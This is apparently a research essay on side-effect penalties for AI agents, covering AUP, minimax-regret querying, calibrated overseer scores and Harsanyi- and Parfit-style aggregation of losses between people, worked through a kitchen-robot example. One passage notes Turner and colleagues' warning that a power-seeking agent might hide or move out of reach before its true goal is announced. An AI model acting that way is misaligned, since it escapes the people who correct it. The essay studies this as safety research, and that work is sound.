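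A better defence concerns a single choice. Suppose Ana has to pick an action herself before she knows what she will want tonight. A standard theorem of decision theory shows that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in a few specified ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some value function. If the robot has Ana's value function, then by minimising expected loss it chooses as she would for herself. The condition is demanding, because the function must record how much each outcome matters to her, including how much more she minds one large loss than several small ones.

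Expected loss also changes with the evidence. A and B are equally bad for Ana when the probability of coffee is 0.625. If the robot relied on the survey in which 70% of respondents preferred coffee, her expected loss from A would be 5.6, and B would be better.

### Worst cases and regret

Under a worst-case rule, Ana's figures are 8 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so B now beats A. B would still beat A if the probability of coffee were 1%. The robot would then make Ana lose 5 for certain to avoid a 1% chance of her losing 8.

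The worst-case rule is also very sensitive to which goals are on the list. One far-fetched goal added to Ana's list can determine the worst case, but it hardly changes her expected loss if it gets a suitably small probability. With a long list of random goals, like the one in AUP, almost anything the robot does will badly damage at least one of them. To use a worst-case rule, the designer therefore has to judge which goals are serious possibilities, and a designer who can do that can often give rough probabilities too.

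Minimax regret is a milder form of caution. An action's regret under a given goal is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available action would have caused under that goal. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret over all the goals is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to agents that are unsure of their reward function, and credit it to the statistician Savage, who suggested it but didn't endorse it.

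With all three actions available, this changes nothing for Ana, because C causes no loss under either goal and so each action's regret equals its loss. Suppose Ben has locked the cupboard that the robot needs for C. If Ana wants coffee, the smallest possible loss is 5, so A has a regret of 3. If she wants tea, A causes no loss, so B has a regret of 5.

| Action | Expected loss | Worst case | Largest regret with C available | Largest regret without C |
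|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

Without C, minimax regret selects A, while the worst-case rule selects B. Choosing A guarantees that, whatever Ana turns out to want, no other available action would have saved her more than 3. This guarantee is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities. The drawback is that the ranking of two actions can depend on a third. Minimax regret ranks A below B while the cupboard is open and above B once Ben has locked it, although neither action has changed and C would have been chosen in the first case anyway. Ana bears only the loss, so it is hard to see why the availability of C should affect how A and B compare for her.

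### Asking first

When a robot can ask, much of this becomes unnecessary. Without C, A has the lower expected loss, at 4. If Ana could name her drink beforehand, the robot would choose B for coffee and A for tea, and her expected loss would fall to 2.5. Asking would therefore save her 1.5 in expected loss, minus the bother of answering.

The agent in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features around it, such as doors, boxes and carpets, into those it may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. It leaves the unsure ones unchanged unless the user permits a change. In the paper's example, the agent has to turn off a switch. The quickest path crosses a carpet and dirties it, and other paths involve moving boxes that may hold something fragile. To avoid tedious questions, the agent first works out which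 features could affect its plan. It doesn't need to ask about one box and one door, because the best plan leaves them alone whatever the user permits.

The agent may then ask one question about a limited number of features, which it chooses by minimax regret. Suppose it can ask about only one feature. Crossing the carpet would save six minutes, and moving a box would save two. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only crossing the carpet, and the regret is six minutes. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only moving the box, and the regret is two minutes, so it asks about the carpet. A bad question wastes time but does no damage, because the agent still changes only what it has permission to change.

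In a simulated office with 10 randomly placed carpets, Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials and compared their method with a faster one that adds features to the question greedily. The greedy method did well when the question could cover only a few features, but did worse than theirs as the number grew. The office always contained a path without carpets, so the agent had a safe option even if the user refused everything. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the agent knows of no such path. The agent then asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

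In these papers, all permissions come from the user. That is right when the carpet belongs to the user, but if it belongs to Ben, the agent should ask Ben.

### A gamble that Ana did not accept

A fairness rule decides between people who each have a claim, so it gives no reason to prefer B here. The coffee drinker and the tea drinker are two possible descriptions of one person, Ana. If she wants tea, nobody wants the coffee, and spoiling it frustrates no one. B is equally bad under both descriptions, but that means only that Ana loses 5 whichever is true.

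A more serious argument for caution, which doesn't depend on treating goals as people, is that Ana never agreed to the gamble. The case for expected loss assumed that she would choose for herself and accept the risk of a bad result in return for a good chance. In fact the robot chooses, and Ana bears the loss if the choice goes wrong. If that loss ruins her, for instance because the spoiled container held medicine she can't replace, the good odds don't help her, because she can't recover the loss on a later evening.

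Part of this argument is about the figure of 8, which is too low for a ruinous loss. With a probability of 0.5, any coffee loss above 10 makes A worse than B on expected loss, without any change of rule. But a designer who has never met Ana may not know that the figure should be higher, which is a good reason to cap the loss that the robot may risk for anyone without asking. It is also a reason to use Ana's attitude to risk instead of the designer's, and to ask her first when possible, as Zhang and colleagues' agent would.

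The argument supports Ana having one claim against having risks imposed on her, not separate claims for coffee and tea. It doesn't make her count for more than Ben because her wishes are less certain. She can waive her objection by telling the robot to take the chance, but she couldn't waive Ben's if action A also harmed him. The argument therefore supports a cautious within-person rule, and how cautious it should be depends on the size of the possible loss and whether anyone has asked that person.

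### When the true goal arrives later

So far the penalty has been an assumption, with only its details left open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives something close to it from a more basic problem, a game between a human and an assistant who share one aim. The human knows the true reward function, but the assistant knows only a probability distribution D over reward functions and has to start acting. At some random moment the human reveals the true function in full, and from then on the assistant follows the best policy for it. The problem is how the assistant should act until then.

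The assistant's total reward has two parts. Before the announcement, the assistant doesn't know its reward function, so its best estimate of the reward is R̄, the average over D. After the announcement, it collects whatever the best policy can still achieve from the state it has reached. It doesn't know in advance which function will be announced, so this part is the average of the best attainable values over D. Turner and colleagues express this average through POWER, which leaves out the current state's reward and rescales the rest. A good policy therefore balances immediate average reward against POWER at the moment of the announcement.

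This becomes simple to compute if the announcement has the same probability *p* at every step. The assistant can then treat the whole problem as ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V_R^{*}(s)\big]$$

and a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ, because each further step before the announcement happens only if the human hasn't spoken yet. The future-task reward is approximately the special case in which D is uniform over functions that reward a single state. Dividing by 1 − *p* and subtracting the value of a baseline gives a form that resembles a side-effect penalty:

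$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V_R^{*}(s_i^{\varnothing})-V_R^{*}(s_i)\big]$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the state after *i* steps, and *s*ᵢ^∅ is the state the baseline policy would have reached by then (where that is random, the formula averages over it). The bracket is the loss for one possible goal, and the formula takes its expected value. The fraction in front serves as the weight λ. It is larger when the designers expect to announce the true goal sooner, because the assistant should then do more to protect its ability to pursue that goal. If they expect to announce it after ten steps on average, *p* is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11, while if they expect to announce it after two, the weight is 1.

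The derivation supports expected loss as a within-person rule, but partly because the game defines a solution as whatever maximises expected reward. Someone who prefers a worst-case rule would reject that definition. The derivation also doesn't justify any particular baseline. The assistant's actions don't affect the baseline value, so subtracting it, or any other fixed sequence of values, leaves the best policy unchanged. The formula also doesn't take absolute values, so rises offset falls. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game, and that choosing whether to count all changes, only falls or absolute changes remains more art than science.

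The other assumptions limit where the result applies:

- The moment of the announcement doesn't depend on the assistant's behaviour. In reality an agent could hide, or wander out of reach, and Turner and colleagues warn that seeking POWER might lead it to do so.
- The human knows the true reward and can communicate all of it at once, and the assistant learns nothing about it before then.
- The same assistant that acted before the announcement pursues the goal afterwards, so the values V* measure its abilities and not Ana's.
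- There is one true reward function. If Ana and Ben both use the kitchen, somebody has to have merged their interests before the game begins.

Turner and colleagues also used the game to grade AUP agents in two gridworlds. Each agent acted for 10 steps, then received a true reward function it hadn't seen. In the world with the crate, AUP scored higher than an agent without a penalty for 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. In the world with the pacing human, it did so for only 49%, with a median difference close to zero. AUP had a large advantage in that world when the true reward included a penalty for bumping into the human. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the two worlds differ under random rewards. One possible explanation is that a collision with the human hardly affects what the agent can do afterwards, in which case it would barely change an average over random goals.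 A variant of AUP without the absolute value produced the same behaviour in both worlds.

### Preference for flexibility

The ability reading draws on an older theory from economics. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices between menus, where a person first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. For example, one menu might contain only coffee, another only tea, and a third both. If Ana knows that she will want coffee, the menu with both is worth no more to her than coffee alone. But if she strictly prefers the menu with both to either of the others, no fixed ranking of the two drinks can explain her preference, because she will drink only one of them, and that one was already available on a shorter menu.

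Kreps proves that such preferences make sense as uncertainty about future tastes, given two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding tea to a menu brings Ana nothing, adding it to a longer version of that menu must bring her nothing either. Her choices then look as though she had a list of possible tastes, worked out the best item on the menu for each, and added up the results:

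$$U(\text{menu})=\sum_{j}\ \max_{x\in\text{menu}} u_j(x)$$

Suppose she will want either coffee or tea, each with probability 0.5. Coffee is worth 8 to her if she wants coffee, tea is worth 6 if she wants tea, and the drink she doesn't want is worth nothing. A menu with only coffee then has an expected value of 4, a menu with only tea 3, and a menu with both 7.

This has the same structure as the future-task formula, which adds up the best result available under each possible goal. Nehring (1999) gives a simpler proof of Kreps's theorem and extends the theory to actions with uncertain results, where the menu a person is left with depends on the state of the world. This is close to Ana's situation, since the robot's action determines which drinks she can still make.

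So for one person, the two readings can share a formula. A designer who wants to preserve Ana's options can treat her as if she were unsure of her tastes, even if she isn't, because the theorem describes only her choices and she may like a longer menu for any number of reasons. The readings differ in what the weights mean and in when to remove an entry. If Ana likes having options, she still loses something when the robot spoils the tea, even though she has asked for coffee.

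The theorem doesn't settle how pessimistic the robot should be. *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (Gorno and Natenzon) keeps only the condition that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. It shows that any such preference fits a person who is unsure of her future tastes and extremely pessimistic about them. Observing that Ana likes longer menus is therefore not enough to choose between an expected-value rule and a worst-case rule for her.

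*Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) points out that representations like Kreps's also can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them. The menus in the earlier example would still be worth 4, 3 and 7 if Ana had a 0.8 probability of wanting coffee, worth 5 to her, and a 0.2 probability of wanting tea, worth 15. If the robot has to spoil one of the drinks, the expected loss is 4 for coffee and 3 for tea under both descriptions, because only the product of probability and value matters. A worst-case rule would protect the coffee under the first description (8 against 6) and the tea under the second (15 against 5), so it needs information that Ana's choices between menus don't contain.

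Knowing how a person's ranking of menus changes with some observable fact can help. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) gives an exact condition under which this information uniquely determines the person's beliefs and values. For example, if Ana cares more about having coffee on the menu when it is cold outside, the weather may indicate something about which taste she expects to have.

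### A common scale within one person

Adding up losses requires a common unit, even if all of them are Ana's. The uncertainty in Kreps's numbers is one version of this problem. If someone multiplies Ana's coffee function by ten and leaves the one for tea alone, her expected loss becomes 40 under A and 27.5 under B. B now ranks ahead of A, although nothing about Ana or the kitchen has changed.

The right scale is the one on which equal numbers matter equally to Ana. In principle, she can help find it by saying whether she would mind more missing coffee on a day she wants coffee or missing tea on a day she wants tea. This is easier than comparing her losses with Ben's, because one person experiences both. It is still not trivial, because she has to imagine a wish she doesn't have at the moment.

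AUP's scaling doesn't solve this, because dividing one total by another doesn't change the goals' relative weights. Suppose coffee and tea are each worth 10 if the robot waits. The penalty before multiplying by λ is then 8/20 = 0.4 for A and 10/20 = 0.5 for B. If the coffee function is multiplied by ten, the scale becomes 110 and the penalties become 80/110 ≈ 0.73 for A and 55/110 = 0.5 for B, so the order changes, as it did for expected loss. Turner and colleagues' 2022 version divides by the number of auxiliary goals instead, which doesn't change their relative weights either.

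Dividing each loss by the value of its own goal would remove the factor of ten, so A would score 0.8 and B 1.0 whatever units the designer used. But this assumes that Ana cares as much about a perfect tea on a tea day as about a perfect coffee on a coffee day. The future-task reward makes a similar assumption by assigning 1 to every task, so finding a teaspoon counts as much as finding insulin.

### Replacing value functions with scores

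The question of units matters more in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a recent successor to AUP. It replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from any source, such as a smaller language model or a simple hand-written check, and calls these sources overseers. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious default action, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores, as in AUP. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn a Q-function for every auxiliary goal, which is impractical when it works with text or code.

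The other change concerns λ. AUP keeps it fixed, whereas Overman and Bayati adjust it after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step *t*, between 0 and 1, α is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η and α both at 0.1, one full violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps offset one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over a long run settles at or below α. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the agent observes the harm it does. Overman and Bayati leave out AUP's scale because λ adjusts automatically.

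Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games in which human annotators had marked the ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty. A target of 10% reduced the rate to 10.9% and the average game reward from 54 to 49. A target of 5% reduced the rate to 6.2%, and they attribute the remaining gap to the run being too short.

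The automatic adjustment controls how much the penalty weighs against the task, but it can't correct the weights within the penalty, because λ multiplies the whole sum. An overseer that scores from 0 to 10 can count for ten times as much as one that scores from 0 to 1, and adding a second overseer for harm roughly doubles the weight on harm. In the games, all five overseers used the same range, which prevents unequal weighting from different ranges only if a point means the same on each scale. The scores also have no probabilities attached, so their sum isn't an expected loss. The overseers represent five criteria that may all be relevant at once, not guesses about what one person wants.

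A designer could still use the method for Ana, with one scoring function for coffee and one for tea, weighted by their probabilities. The guarantee would then cover the average harm over many evenings. Overman and Bayati note that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, so it wouldn't protect her from a single ruinous loss. The designer would also have to limit what the robot may risk without asking.

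## Combining the losses of distinct people

Once each bystander has a single figure, the robot can compare its three actions. In this table, Ana's figures are expected losses, while Ben's losses are certain.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Sum | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The sum rule selects B and the worst-off rule selects A. Ana loses 1 more under B than under A, and Ben loses 3 less. If one person bore both changes, the trade would be easy to accept. A designer who chooses B also accepts it between two people, and so adds up losses across people as well as across each person's possible goals. Someone who chooses A still adds up Ana's possible losses but won't set her loss against Ben's gain in the same way.

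### Harsanyi's theorem

The best argument for adding at both levels comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). By then, many economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi derived the sum from premises about risk, without assuming that people's utilities should be added.

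The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. It also relies on expected utility theory, which gives every outcome a number and ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises for a fixed group of people:

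- The overall ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys expected utility theory.
- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys it too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that there are utility functions *u*ᵢ, one for each person *i*, such that the better lottery is always the one with the larger total of expected utilities:

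$$EU(p)=\sum_i\sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x*.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people who are to receive fruit, and a similar argument works for losses. Suppose Ana may lose *a* and Ben may lose *b*. Write D(*a*, *b*) for how bad it is overall if both losses happen, with D(0, 0) equal to zero. Now compare two coin tosses. In the shared toss, both losses happen on heads and neither happens on tails. In the split toss, only Ana loses on heads and only Ben loses on tails. Ana has a one-in-two chance of losing *a* in either toss, and Ben has the same chance of losing *b*. The tosses are equally good for each of them and so, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. Expected utility theory makes the badness of a toss the average of its two results:

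$$\tfrac12 D(a,b)+\tfrac12 D(0,0)=\tfrac12 D(a,0)+\tfrac12 D(0,b)$$

Since D(0, 0) is zero, D(*a*, *b*) equals D(*a*, 0) + D(0, *b*). If Ben loses nothing whatever the outcome, the Pareto principle also requires the overall ranking of gambles to match Ana's, so D(*a*, 0) must be proportional to *a*. Likewise, D(0, *b*) must be proportional to *b*. The overall badness is therefore a weighted sum of the two losses.

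Anyone who minds inequality will object to the comparison of the tosses. The shared toss treats Ana and Ben alike however the coin lands, while the split toss guarantees that one of them suffers alone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics therefore keep the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain and reject it for lotteries. Others reject expected utility theory for the overall ranking. In an example from Parfit's *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless doctors cure them, and the doctors can cure only one. Saving Jack is as good as saving Jill, so under expected utility theory, tossing a coin is exactly as good as simply picking Jack. Parfit concludes that the doctors ought to toss the coin, because that gives Jill a chance. A robot that minimises the sum of losses has no reason to toss a coin, so if it had to cause the same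 loss to either Ana or Ben every evening, it could pick Ben every time.

Even if we accept all three premises, they don't determine how much each person should count. The unit of a person's utility scale is arbitrary, so the theorem shows only that some set of weights exists. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares this to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count more. In a penalty, the weights are the caring coefficients αᵢ, which the designer still has to choose.

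The utilities that Harsanyi's theorem adds up represent how lotteries compare for each person. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory offered one, so there was no other quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. Whoever is right, the theorem does not support a penalty that adds up lost steps if losing 8 steps is more than twice as bad for Ana as losing 4.

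Finally, the theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people whose beliefs may differ and may be vague. A Pareto principle based on each person's own beliefs still leads to a weighted sum of utilities. But at least one person gets a weight of zero unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible, and even a slight disagreement can rule out such a distribution. A side-effect penalty avoids this by using the robot's probabilities for everyone. As a result, the robot might reject an action that Ana and Ben both prefer based on their own beliefs.

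### The impartial observer

The theorem does not fix the weights, but Harsanyi's other argument makes them equal. It considers the choice a purely self-interested observer would make with an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the kitchen, the observer has a 1/2 chance of being Ben, a 1/4 chance of being Ana wanting coffee and a 1/4 chance of being Ana wanting tea. The observer's expected loss is 4 under A, 3 under B and 3.5 under C, which is half of each sum in the table.

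The observer has to imagine having Ben's tastes as well as being in his position. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, represents this with a single function *V*(*A*, *R*), where *A* is a person's position, including the resources available to them, and *R* lists the psychological characteristics that make people's utilities differ. All differences between people go into *R*, so *V* is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admits that we know *V* only roughly and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he doesn't think this makes the comparisons meaningless.

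This is the one-rule position's most direct link to penalties. A wish for coffee or tea is also a psychological characteristic, so it belongs in R. For the observer, being Ana with a different taste and being Ben both mean having a different R, and it's hard to see why the two changes should follow different rules.

The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing who they were, but he thought they would follow maximin. An observer who applies a worst-case rule to who they will be judges a society by its worst-off member. So ignorance of one's identity leads to the sum only with Harsanyi's added assumption that the observer treats uncertainty about identity like any other risk.

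A generalised version of the observer theorem relaxes this assumption. Suppose one policy makes Ana lose 8 for certain and costs Ben nothing, while another tosses a coin to decide which of them loses 8. The observer has a one-in-two chance of losing 8 under both. Under the first policy, the risk comes entirely from an identity lottery, which decides who the observer will be. Under the second, it comes from an outcome lottery, which each person faces in their own life. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. An observer who prefers the second policy, for instance because it gives both people a chance, can still use expected values for each person. But they then have to apply a curved function φ before averaging over people:

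$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(L_i)$$

L*ᵢ* is person *i*'s expected loss, and φ grows faster as the loss gets larger. This assumes that everyone starts equally well off. If φ squares the losses, the sums are 32 for A, 26 for B and 49 for C, and the observer still chooses B. With fourth powers, the sums are 512, 626 and 2,401, and A becomes best. If φ is linear, the result is Harsanyi's sum again. An impartial observer can therefore use one rule to calculate each person's expected loss and another to combine the losses of distinct people.

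### When two sums make one

Suppose the designer accepts Harsanyi's conclusion and adds up losses at both levels, with rises in value offsetting falls. The penalty then multiplies out to a flat sum with weights αᵢP(Vᵢⱼ), as the indexed reward of Alamdari and colleagues does. The flat sum ranks every set of actions exactly as the two-level penalty does, so leaving out the owners does no harm once the weights are right. With coefficients of 1 for Ana and Ben, the weights are 0.5 for coffee, 0.5 for tea and 1 for Ben. Halving them so that they add up to 1 gives the observer's probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

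To set the weights, the designer still needs to know which person each entry belongs to, because each person's weights must add up to that person's coefficient. If every entry counts equally, listing two more drinks that Ana might want doubles her influence.

The weights can also go wrong later, when the robot rules out a possible goal. Suppose Ana says she wants tea, so the robot removes the coffee entry. Her full weight should now move to tea, which makes the totals 4 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so A is the best action. But if the robot treats the flat list as one probability distribution, it will rescale the remaining weights from 1/4 to 1/3 for Ana and from 1/2 to 2/3 for Ben, leaving Ana with a third less influence than before she answered. The totals are then about 2.7 for A, 2.3 for B and 4.7 for C, so the robot chooses B and Ana loses 5 instead of nothing.

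### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously. As Parfit explains the phrase, a benefit to one person can't compensate another for a burden. When Ana accepts a small loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, she gets the gain herself, but under B she bears an extra loss and Ben gets the benefit.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives an example in which a family with two children has to decide where to live. The first child is healthy, and the second has a painful handicap. In the city the second child would get special treatment, while in the suburb the first would flourish. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, puts figures on how well each child would do, and warns that they suggest more precision than there could be:

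| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, which favours the city, although the sum favours the suburb. Now suppose the same two columns describe one child, who is equally likely to turn out healthy or not. The expected values are 15 in the city and 17 in the suburb. A parent could reasonably choose the suburb, because the child who risks losing 1 is also the child who may gain 5.

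Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) build an argument on this kind of contrast in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. A young adult will develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before anyone knows which. One treatment would improve the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that the patient could sit up all day but would still need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment completely. Neither treatment would help with the other condition. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite survey data in which people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments.

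If the patient is indifferent, a stranger who chooses on the patient's behalf and thinks of nobody else may be indifferent too. Now suppose there are two patients, one certain to have the very severe impairment and the other the slight one, and the stranger can treat only one of them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should now help the patient who would be worse off. The possible benefits are the same, but their relative weight has shifted because they go to different people, so a loss no longer comes with a chance of gain for the same person.

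Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the sum rule gives the wrong result for two patients and that a rival view gives the wrong result for one patient. For penalties, this argument supports using expected loss within a person and giving more weight to the worse off when combining losses across people. It doesn't support maximin in particular.

### Parfit's replies

According to the rival Priority View, we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are. The strength of these reasons depends on a person's absolute level of well-being, not on how they compare with others. Parfit compares this to climbers at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone is below them.

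A penalty built on this view could square each possible loss, weight it by its probability and add up the results. For the kitchen, this gives 48 for A, 26 for B and 49 for C. A does badly because Ana's possible loss of 8 counts as 64 before weighting, just as it would if someone were certain to lose 8 in half of a large number of kitchens. The generalised observer instead squares Ana's expected loss of 4, giving A a total of 32. With fourth powers, the two methods disagree about which of A and B is worse. The Priority View gives 2,304 for A and 626 for B, while the observer gives 512 for A and 626 for B. The Priority View thus also uses a single, curved rule at both levels.

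Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the extra weight has no place within one person's prospects. Parfit answers with the case of Dick, an unconscious patient who is equally likely to become very severely or slightly disabled. His doctors can partly cure the more severe condition or wholly cure the milder one, and the second option would give a slightly greater benefit. Parfit argues that doctors who can't ask Dick should be cautious and treat the severe condition, although Dick could rationally prefer the other treatment. If he is awake and does prefer it, they should respect his choice. The robot owes Ana much the same caution when it gambles on her behalf, and in both cases the person has one claim, not two competing ones.

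Another reply concerns two strangers, Tom and Ted. We can either raise a badly off person from level 10 to 20 or raise a well off person from level 80 to 91. Suppose first that only Tom is involved, and that he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. Helping him if he is well off gives him an expected level of 50.5, against 50 for helping him if he is badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept choosing the higher expected level in this case. Now suppose that one of the two men is at 10 and the other at 80, and we don't know which is which. Otsuka thinks we should help the one who is badly off. But Tom's prospects are the same in both cases. Parfit asks why Tom's complaint, if he turns out to be badly off and we didn't help him, would be justified in one case and not in the other.

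Otsuka answers that in the two-person case, someone else has a competing claim and received the benefit that Tom could have had. When only Tom is involved, we can tell him that the odds were in his favour. Parfit replies that we could tell him the same thing when Ted is involved. This is a strong reply to anyone who compares people only by their expected levels. A two-level penalty with expected loss inside would give each man an expected level of 50.5 for helping whoever is well off and 50 for helping whoever is badly off. Under the sum rule, the worst-off rule or the Nash product, we would help whoever is well off and leave somebody at 10. But this problem comes from comparing people after taking expectations, and a designer could avoid it by comparing them in each possible case first. The problem is no reason to treat Tom's possible levels as if they belonged to different people.

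Parfit also argues that the shift in weight can't be about how good the outcomes are. He imagines that Jack is 40 and unconscious. With a safe treatment Jack will live to 70, and with a risky one he is equally likely to live to 60 or 90. Suppose that Jack's possible gain of 20 years slightly outweighs his possible loss of 10. In another case, the risky treatment would expose Jack to the loss and give Jill the chance of the gain. If Jill's gain makes the outcome better by less than Jack's loss makes it worse, then 20 extra years for Jill must be worth less than 20 extra years for Jack, which can't be right because Jill matters just as much.

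He still agrees that the risky treatment may be wrong when Jill gets the gain and Jack the loss, and explains this by people's life expectancies:

| | Jack | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment for both | 70 | 70 |
| Jack bears both the risk and the chance | 75 | 70 |
| Jack bears the risk, Jill has the chance | 65 | 80 |

The total is 145 in both risky cases, but Jack's expectancy is only 65 if Jill has the chance of the gain. Parfit therefore adds a principle that gives priority to people with worse prospects, as well as to people who are in fact worse off. This lets him accept the shift in weight and still reject Otsuka and Voorhoeve's explanation for it.

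To apply the new principle, a penalty needs each person's expected level. A flat penalty can't calculate it without information that the 60 and 70 are Jack's and the 70 and 90 are Jill's. Parfit's reply may save the Priority View as a moral theory, but it does so by adding a step at the level of persons, which the two-level penalty has and the flat penalty lacks.

Porter (2012) argues in *In Defence of the Priority View* that the Priority View is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, and that Otsuka and Voorhoeve can at most accuse it of disregarding the unity of the individual. Even if that accusation is true, he says, it doesn't straightforwardly count against a view about distributive justice. A designer can't dismiss it as easily, because a penalty has to combine Ana's possible goals before it distributes anything between her and Ben.

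One of Parfit's examples in favour of priority also depends on tracking whose suffering is whose. In one imagined world, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer one minute of it. The second world contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. There is no inequality in either world, so a dislike of inequality can't explain this. The Priority View can, because each of the fifteen people is so much worse off. But if we added up the minutes without tracking who suffered them, the second world would look worse. To get Parfit's answer, we have to add up the minutes within each life and then give extra weight to the worst lives.

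### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain goals

In most of these cases, we know what is good for each person but not what will happen to them. In Ana's case, the robot knows what action A will do but not which drink matters to her.

Harsanyi's theorem can cover this. In Greaves's statement of it, an outcome must specify everything that matters to anyone's well-being, so it includes Ana's taste. The theorem then requires a ranking of lotteries over Ana's own tastes by how good they are for her. Making that ranking takes some imagination, but less than comparing being Ana with being Ben.

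Only part of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's argument applies to Ana. She has only one claim, whichever drink she wants, so the reason for treating her two goals differently from two people still holds. But telling her that the odds were in her favour works less well than telling the young adult the same thing. The young adult doesn't know which impairment will come, whereas Ana may have wanted coffee all week, in which case A was never a good bet from her point of view. Tea seemed just as likely only because the robot didn't know what she wanted. That may excuse the robot for doing its best with poor evidence, but she never had a chance of gain that could make up for the risk.

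If Ana hasn't yet decided what she will want, the odds are part of her own prospects, and the argument applies in full. If she has decided but the robot doesn't know her wish, using expected loss needs another justification, such as doing as well as possible on the evidence. There is then a stronger case for asking her or limiting what the robot may risk. Neither case justifies letting Ben bear Ana's loss as if he were another of her possible preferences.

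Turner has sketched MP-AUP, a version of AUP for several clients that relies on the parallel between the two levels. Suppose two clients want different drinks and negotiate a weight θ for the first client's reward function and 1 − θ for the second's. If θ is above one half, the best policy is usually to specialise in the first client's drink, and if it is below one half, in the second's. Specialising destroys options the clients might want later, when they renegotiate or change their minds. An MP-AUP agent stays put until the clients correct it with a new reward function. Turner motivates this by analogy with an agent that is uncertain about its one true goal and learns more over time.

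Turner says that uncertainty about a reward isn't obviously equivalent to a Harsanyi-style mixture of several people's rewards. For plain sums, the arithmetic is the same, because a weight can replace a probability. The two cases differ when new information arrives. An agent that learns its one true goal can forget the others, but a new agreement between two clients changes θ and leaves both of them wanting a drink. Both clients also lose something while they wait. Turner had spent less than 20 hours on the idea and hadn't thought much about cases with more than two clients.

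### Coefficients under the worst-off rule

A designer who wants a separate rule between people can start from the worst-off formula in the preprint of *Be Considerate*. Alamdari and colleagues reward the agent at the end of its task according to

$$\min_i\ \alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_{ij}(s')$$

The minimum picks out the person with the lowest product of expected value and caring coefficient. A larger coefficient should give a person more protection, as it does under the sum rule, but this formula gives them less whenever the values are positive. Suppose that Ana and Ben would each have a value of 10 if the robot did nothing.

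| Action | Ana's value | Ben's value | Minimum if αᵢ is 1 for both | Minimum if αᵢ is 3 for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
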